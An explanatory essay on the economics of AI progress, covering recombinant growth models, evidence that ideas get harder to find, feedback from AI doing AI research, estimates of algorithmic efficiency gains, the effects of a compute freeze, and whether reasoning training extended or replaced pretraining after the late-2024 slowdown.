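Advances might never run out if new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this possibility, comparing research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try, so doubling the ideas from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

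But researchers have to turn a promising pair into something usable, and Weitzman concludes that their capacity to do so ultimately limits growth more than the supply of potential ideas does. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, its researchers can test 500 pairs a year, and one pair in 50 works. They gain ten ideas in the first year, an increase of 10%. By the time they have 200 ideas, they still gain ten a year, but that is an increase of only 5%, and nearly 15,000 pairs remain untested. The field can keep growing at 10% a year only if its testing capacity also grows at that rate.

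The economist Charles Jones points out that combinations therefore have almost no formal role in the growth rate of Weitzman's model. His paper *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) gives them a larger role. If any set of ingredients makes a possible recipe, n ingredients make 2^n recipes. If very good recipes are also exponentially rare, the quality of the best of K recipes is roughly proportional to ln K. For 2^n recipes, ln K is n·ln 2, so the quality of the best recipe is roughly proportional to the number of ingredients.

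Ten extra ingredients multiply the number of recipes by 1,024 but add only about 7 units to the quality of the best one, whether the field started with ten ingredients or a hundred. Combining ingredients therefore escapes one kind of diminishing returns, because each ingredient adds as much to quality as the last, and exponential growth in ingredients produces exponential growth in quality. But somebody has to find the best recipe, and 100 ingredients make about 10^30 recipes.

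Combining parts can also slow improvement, because changing one part of a design often upsets others. James McNerney and colleagues modelled this in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011). In their model, an engineer picks a component at random and redesigns it along with every component it affects. The engineer keeps the new version only if the group as a whole costs less. When each redesign involves d components, cost falls with the number of attempts, m, roughly as

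cost ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. With γ at 1 and no links between components (d = 1), ten times as many attempts cut the cost to a tenth. With groups of three, they cut it by only a little more than half, and getting to a tenth takes a thousand times as many attempts. A random redesign now has to come up with good versions of three parts at once. If each has a 10% chance of being good, all three are good only 0.1% of the time.

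Engineers can reduce d with a modular design, in which they can change one part without disturbing the rest. Language models are only partly modular. Developers can connect a new software tool without retraining the model, but the model's abilities share parameters, so training that improves one ability can damage another.

### One product and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and let that productivity change as technology improves:

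growth = α·S·A^(−β)

Growth is the percentage increase in A, the level of technology. S is the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant, unrelated to the gap between S-curves above. If β is zero, the same number of researchers achieves the same percentage improvement every year. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and growth stays constant only if the number of researchers grows β times as fast as A.

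Moore's law is their clearest example. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. β is about 0.2, which means each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by about 15%. That increase compounded over more than 20 doublings.

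A positive β slows progress without imposing a ceiling. If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the formula implies that density would have been doubling every 3.4 years by 1981 and every eight years by 2014.

Moore's law concerns one product, and research productivity can fall for one product without falling across the economy. Suppose research on every product becomes half as productive each decade, but a new product appears each decade, with its easy discoveries still to be made. Researchers who always moved to the newest product would see no decline. In the same way, research on each approach to AI could run into diminishing returns while the field as a whole did not.

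Bloom and colleagues tested this possibility on the whole American economy, where growth from new products counts too. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in growth, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. New products had not offset the decline. Their estimate of β for the economy is about 3, so when the level of technology doubles, the next 1% of growth takes about eight times as many researchers.

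A fall in growth per researcher across the economy also doesn't show that ideas are getting harder to find within each product. It could happen because a growing number of researchers are spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual products as well, and found declines everywhere they looked, including in crops and medicines.

### Replies to Bloom and colleagues

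In reply, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. If a team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre every year, it raises yields by 2% when they are 100 bushels and by 1% when they are 200. Bloom and colleagues would record a decline, although the team still adds two bushels a year.

Chip research shows diminishing returns when progress is measured in percentage growth, but not when it is measured in transistors added. Density rose about three-million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Percentages still seem the better measure for AI, because forecasts of its progress usually extrapolate a rate of doubling.

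The economist Teresa Fort and her colleagues raise a stronger objection in a 2025 study. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they measured separately how many ideas firms get from research and how much growth firms get from ideas. Firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar of research, and their ability to turn ideas into growth was strong and fairly stable. Instead, a growth trend common to all firms had weakened. If this is right, some of the economy-wide decline that Bloom and colleagues attribute to research has other causes.

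However, Fort and her colleagues count patents as ideas, and a patent may represent a smaller advance than it did 40 years ago. Their result also doesn't explain Moore's law, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip technology directly rather than counting patents.

Even if ideas get harder to find, growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough. For most of the past century this has meant hiring more researchers, which can't go on at the same pace forever. AI systems could provide some of the extra effort.

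### AI that does AI research

Under Bloom and colleagues' equation, better technology makes the next improvement harder. But if AI does research, better AI also adds to the research effort, which works in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or chips. In the simplest version of their model, this requires

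L = (return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the effect of algorithms about 6.5. L then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

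Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point actually makes engineers 9% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

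The comparison between 9% and 15% is fragile because an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points made no difference and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 19% per point, which is above the 15% threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. It relies on a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

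The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other values, a loop that weak would mean AI had raised research productivity by only about 30% to 60% over those 16 points. That range overlaps with the results of a METR survey, in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 40% to 100% more productive. Naam's estimate therefore looks plausible for the recent past, though it could miss a recent increase.

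Naam argues against a runaway explosion, but he still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He suggests that just maintaining the current pace may require better AI.

A loop too weak to run away can still offset some of the diminishing returns. In the simple model, with training computation held constant, it multiplies the long-run rate of algorithmic progress that other growing inputs would support by

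1 / (1 − L)

An effect of 9% per point makes L about 0.56 and the multiplier about 2.3. If L is only 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam's estimate implies, the multiplier is 1.1 to 1.25. The loop in effect reduces β by the fraction L, so if the other inputs stopped growing, progress would still slow, but more gradually.

Cunningham and colleagues leave another loop out of this calibration. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. This loop would raise the total even if AI did no research.

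But L may not stay constant. If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup, as in the formula for two necessary processes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. Some of the easier work also has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. The result could be what they call a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then fades. Even a lasting acceleration might mainly affect work that software can check, and broader abilities much less.

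*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples, which soon takes the fruit within its reach and then needs help with the rest. METR tested this kind of work on the NanoGPT speedrun by having six AI models start from the 78th record and letting them spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

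Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Starting from the 78th record made the test hard, because people had already made the easiest improvements. But the agents' returns still diminished much faster than people's, even though speed is easy to measure, which should have favoured AI.

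## How far AI's other advances depend on scaling

AI agents can't yet sustain progress by themselves because they exhaust the easy improvements quickly. For now, progress depends on a combination of other advances, from better chips to new training methods, which protects the field from a stall only if those advances don't fail together.

Suppose three sources of progress each have a 20% chance of stopping within five years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three stop is 0.8%. If half of each source's risk instead comes from a shared cause that would stop all three at once, such as a shortage of computing power, that chance rises to about 10%, even though each source still has a 20% chance of stopping.

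Computation is the obvious candidate for a shared cause, because most other advances in AI either use more computation or came from experiments that used more.

### What a freeze would stop

If the computation available to AI developers stopped growing, they would still have their current chips, so they could train models as large as today's and run as many experiments as they do now.

By the OECD's figures, higher spending supplied about 80% of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation supplied about 20%. A freeze would by definition end both, but developers could still get more out of the chips they have. Lu divides efficiency into four factors: the chip itself, the number format (less precise numbers take less energy to process), the network's architecture, and the software that keeps the chips busy. Of these, at most the first two require new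 chips.

Better data would still help. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of seven training recipes and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, models trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth of the computation to match the scores of models trained on the 2019 text. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut computation only by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so better text would have helped even if nobody had improved the recipes.

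Another limit on this source is that most of the collections are selected from the same crawl of the web, which Patel and Han describe as a finite stock. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Developers can create new training data by having one model teach another, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it does little to improve the strongest model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), however, concludes that data shortages in general would slow a rapid acceleration in AI but not prevent it.

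Inference compute would have to come out of the fixed stock, so a model could think longer about each question only if it answered fewer questions or used less compute per token. Tokens have become much cheaper. Lu cites a finding that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on one test fell more than 280-fold in two years, though some of that presumably came from better chips. More thinking doesn't always help. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor describe testing a method that generates answers until a checker accepts one. When the checker was slightly unreliable, performance on coding tasks often peaked after about ten attempts and then fell.

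The software tools around a model depend least on growth in computation. Epoch AI lists an estimate that one technique for improving a finished model usually helps as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation. Such gains don't always carry over to the next model. In a test of reproducing published research from its code, Narayanan and colleagues found that the best system solved 38% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24% with o1-mini, a reasoning model. They suspected one reason was that the surrounding software was designed for ordinary language models.

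| Source of progress | If computation stopped growing | What could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They would add no more computation | The cost and energy use of the same work |
| Spending | It would buy no more computation | Research staff and data |
| Data | Progress would continue, but larger collections would be harder to use | Selection, new sources and examples written by experts |
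| Training algorithms | Progress would slow, and old ideas would stop gaining value from scale | Methods that work better at today's scale |
| Reasoning training | It could grow only by taking computation from other uses | The choice of problems and the reliability of the checking |
| Inference compute | More thinking per answer would mean fewer answers | The cost of each token |
| Tools around the model | Progress would mostly continue | Software, and access to information and other programs |

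The entry for training algorithms is the hardest to judge. If they improve quickly without more computation, a freeze might not matter much.

### How fast training methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of three each year. This is the best-known estimate, and Epoch AI has collected it alongside later ones by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Scher, and by another team that included Ho.

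| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (across different families of models) |
| Scher, 2025, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
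| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |

Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold and a tenfold yearly gain to 100,000-fold. The rate Patel and Han measured would compound to less than tenfold over the same period.

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so the results can depend on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives an example of how the method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho's 2024 estimate also treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any one time. Correcting for that could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

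Most of these estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress, because they only compare a model's computation with its performance. For the same reason, they can count an old algorithm as new progress when a larger computer makes it more useful.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older network, to the transformer, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

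They then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to almost 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The gap widens like this if the transformer has a larger exponent in its scaling law. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−b1) for the old network and as C^(−b2) for the new one, the gain from switching is proportional to

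C^(1 − b1/b2)

where C is the computation that the old network would need. If b1 is three-quarters of b2, using 10,000 times as much computation makes the gain ten times as large, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the scale of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both bring larger gains at larger scales. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from applying two ideas on ever larger computers.

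The apparent rate of progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. As training runs grow, a modern design called a mixture of experts gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Researchers also know much less about scaling LSTMs than about scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain when the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller. Ho and colleagues had tested for changing exponents in data from published models and found the effect negligible. A controlled experiment is better at detecting such an effect, but only a much larger one could show how large it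 is today.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But a freeze at today's level would be milder than one might infer from their small-scale results, which describe how much the inventions helped on tiny computers. Under a freeze, developers could still test a new idea as good as the transformer on the large computers they already own, and get its full benefit at that scale. They would lose only the further gains that this idea and older ones would have brought on even larger computers.

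Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which that loss would be complete. In this case, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit growing computers because they expected their computers to grow. Under a lasting freeze, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit the computers they already have, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

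In the NanoGPT speedrun, people kept finding ways to speed up training without moving to a larger model, but the gains became much smaller. The first 21 of the 82 changes cut training time 15-fold, an average gain of about 14% each, and involved almost every part of the process, including the network, the number format and the code. The other 61 added only a factor of 2.2, or about 1.3% each. Because the contest measures time, faster code counts as an improvement even if it leaves the amount of computation unchanged.

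### How much a freeze might slow research

A freeze would also slow the search for new methods, because research itself uses computation. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in the number of researchers and the growth in computation, weighted by how much developers spend on each. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model goes to researchers' pay.

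Research effort now grows about threefold a year. If the number of researchers kept tripling every year but computation stopped growing, research effort would grow by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, a year. With the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues assume, growth in algorithmic efficiency would eventually slow to the same rate.

Efficiency and computation together now grow about twelvefold a year, which lowers a model's loss by about 12% a year. Under the freeze they would grow 1.44-fold, and the loss would fall by about 1.8% a year. These figures assume that efficiency currently improves threefold a year. If it improves tenfold, the loss now falls by 17% a year and would fall by 3.8% under the freeze.

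By this rough calculation, progress in pretraining would slow by more than three-quarters but not stop. Even that much progress assumes that the number of researchers can keep tripling and that they can partly make up for missing computation. An attempt to measure how well they can do so was inconclusive.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now "looking for the next thing". Many people in the industry decided that making models larger no longer worked.

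Narayanan and colleagues called that conclusion premature. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but said the cause could be technical trouble with training across several data centres, as well as disappointing results. They also noted that Sutskever now ran a startup with much less money than OpenAI and needed investors to believe it could compete.

OpenAI had already released a preview of a replacement, its first reasoning model o1, in September 2024, about two months before the reports. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computation. The reasoning models also needed far more computation to produce their answers.

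GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published figures for either model. GPT-5 also used much less than Grok 4, yet METR gave it a longer time horizon. In early 2026, Epoch AI said that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and suggested that better data was the most likely explanation.

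This is good evidence that AI can keep improving when the largest training runs stop growing. It is much weaker evidence that AI could keep improving if total computation stopped growing, because developers were still expanding other uses of computation. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Meanwhile, the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year.

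Narayanan and colleagues also made predictions that have held up fairly well. They expected reasoning models to improve rapidly in the short term, mostly in subjects like mathematics and programming where answers are clearly right or wrong. They also thought reasoning models' poor results in systems that act over many steps were fixable. METR's time horizons have since risen, which suggests that developers fixed much of the problem.

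### How long reasoning training can grow quickly

Ord expected a slowdown because reasoning training would soon be too large to keep growing faster than total budgets. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to train o3 as to train o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, says that tenfold increase almost certainly refers only to reasoning training.

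The time it takes reasoning training to catch up with the largest training runs is

t = ln(T/R) / (ln gR − ln gT)

where T is the computation in the largest training runs, R is the amount in reasoning training, and gR and gT are the factors by which the two grow each year.

Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 operations for the reasoning training of its R1 model, which performed about as well as o1. That is about a fifth of the computation used to pretrain R1's base model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26 operations. If computation for reasoning training grew tenfold every four months and the total for the largest runs grew fourfold a year, reasoning training would catch up in about 11 months. If the starting figure were ten times too high, catching up would take only five months longer, so the poor data on how much computation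 companies use doesn't affect the forecast much.

Google DeepMind's study suggests that reasoning training has since caught up, or nearly has, but METR's time horizons were still rising quickly in 2026. Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility because better data and algorithms might have contributed more to the progress than extra computation. It had also warned that developers might run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of chips.

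If total computation were completely frozen, a training stage would have even less room to grow. One that uses 1% of a fixed budget can grow at most a hundredfold, and one that uses half can only double. Reasoning training has already used up most of the advantage of starting small. A new kind of training that starts small could again grow quickly for a year or two, even with no increase in total computation, but somebody would have to invent it first.

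### A new approach or the old one extended

The late-2024 episode could be evidence that a field survives when its leading approach stops producing gains, but only if reasoning models count as a different approach. Arguably they do, because their training rewards correct answers, while pretraining only rewards predicting the next token. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the method "a powerful new paradigm" in January 2025. Narayanan and colleagues argue that making models larger required no algorithmic breakthroughs, whereas the techniques for using more inference compute differ from problem to problem.

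But a reasoning model starts as a pretrained language model and usually runs on the same kind of network. Developers then improve it by adding computation and data. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues call reinforcement learning the "new scaling frontier" for language models and say it unlocks new capabilities in a base model. Epoch AI, which separated reasoning models from others in its study of acceleration, warns that the division isn't clean. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

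In late 2024, Sutskever placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he later dated it to 2020–2025, give or take a few years. The first reasoning models came after the 2010s, so they fall within the age of scaling only by his later dates.

As with lithography and disk drives, whether reasoning training counts as a new approach or an extension of the old one depends on what is supposed to have reached a limit. The reports of late 2024 were about larger pretraining runs, and reasoning training is a new approach compared with those. LeCun and other critics usually make a broader claim about language models. Under that claim, reasoning training is an extension, because it still produces a language model that improves with scale.

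If it is a new approach, pretraining may have been near its limit in 2024, and AI kept improving anyway. That would be a counterexample to the inference that a field stalls when its approach is exhausted, but a limited one, because the new approach needed the old one's models and came from the same laboratories. It provides little evidence about how long it would take to develop a successor that had to start again without language models, as LeCun's world models might.

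If reasoning training extends the old approach, people who announced in 2024 that language models had reached a dead end were premature. In that case, the argument for a stall failed because it wrongly assumed the approach was near its limit, and AI's ability to replace an exhausted approach was not tested. Language models could still be near their limit now. Critics can make the same argument with a later date, but they should explain why they expect to be right about the limit this time.

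It is also possible that pretraining had not reached its limit. GPT-4.5's technical gains were in line with the scaling laws, so larger pretraining runs may have kept working while reasoning training offered more improvement for the money. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. No pretraining run could have matched that return, even if pretraining was following the scaling laws exactly. In that case, switching to reasoning training would have been a sensible use of money, and it would not be evidence of what happens when an approach reaches its limit.

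Optimists can't count the episode both as a successful replacement of the original approach and as proof that the approach never reached its limit. They have to choose one reading, as critics do with the ARC-AGI results.

Reasoning training depends on computation whether or not it is called scaling. It now draws on the same supply of chips as pretraining, so a lasting shortage would slow both.
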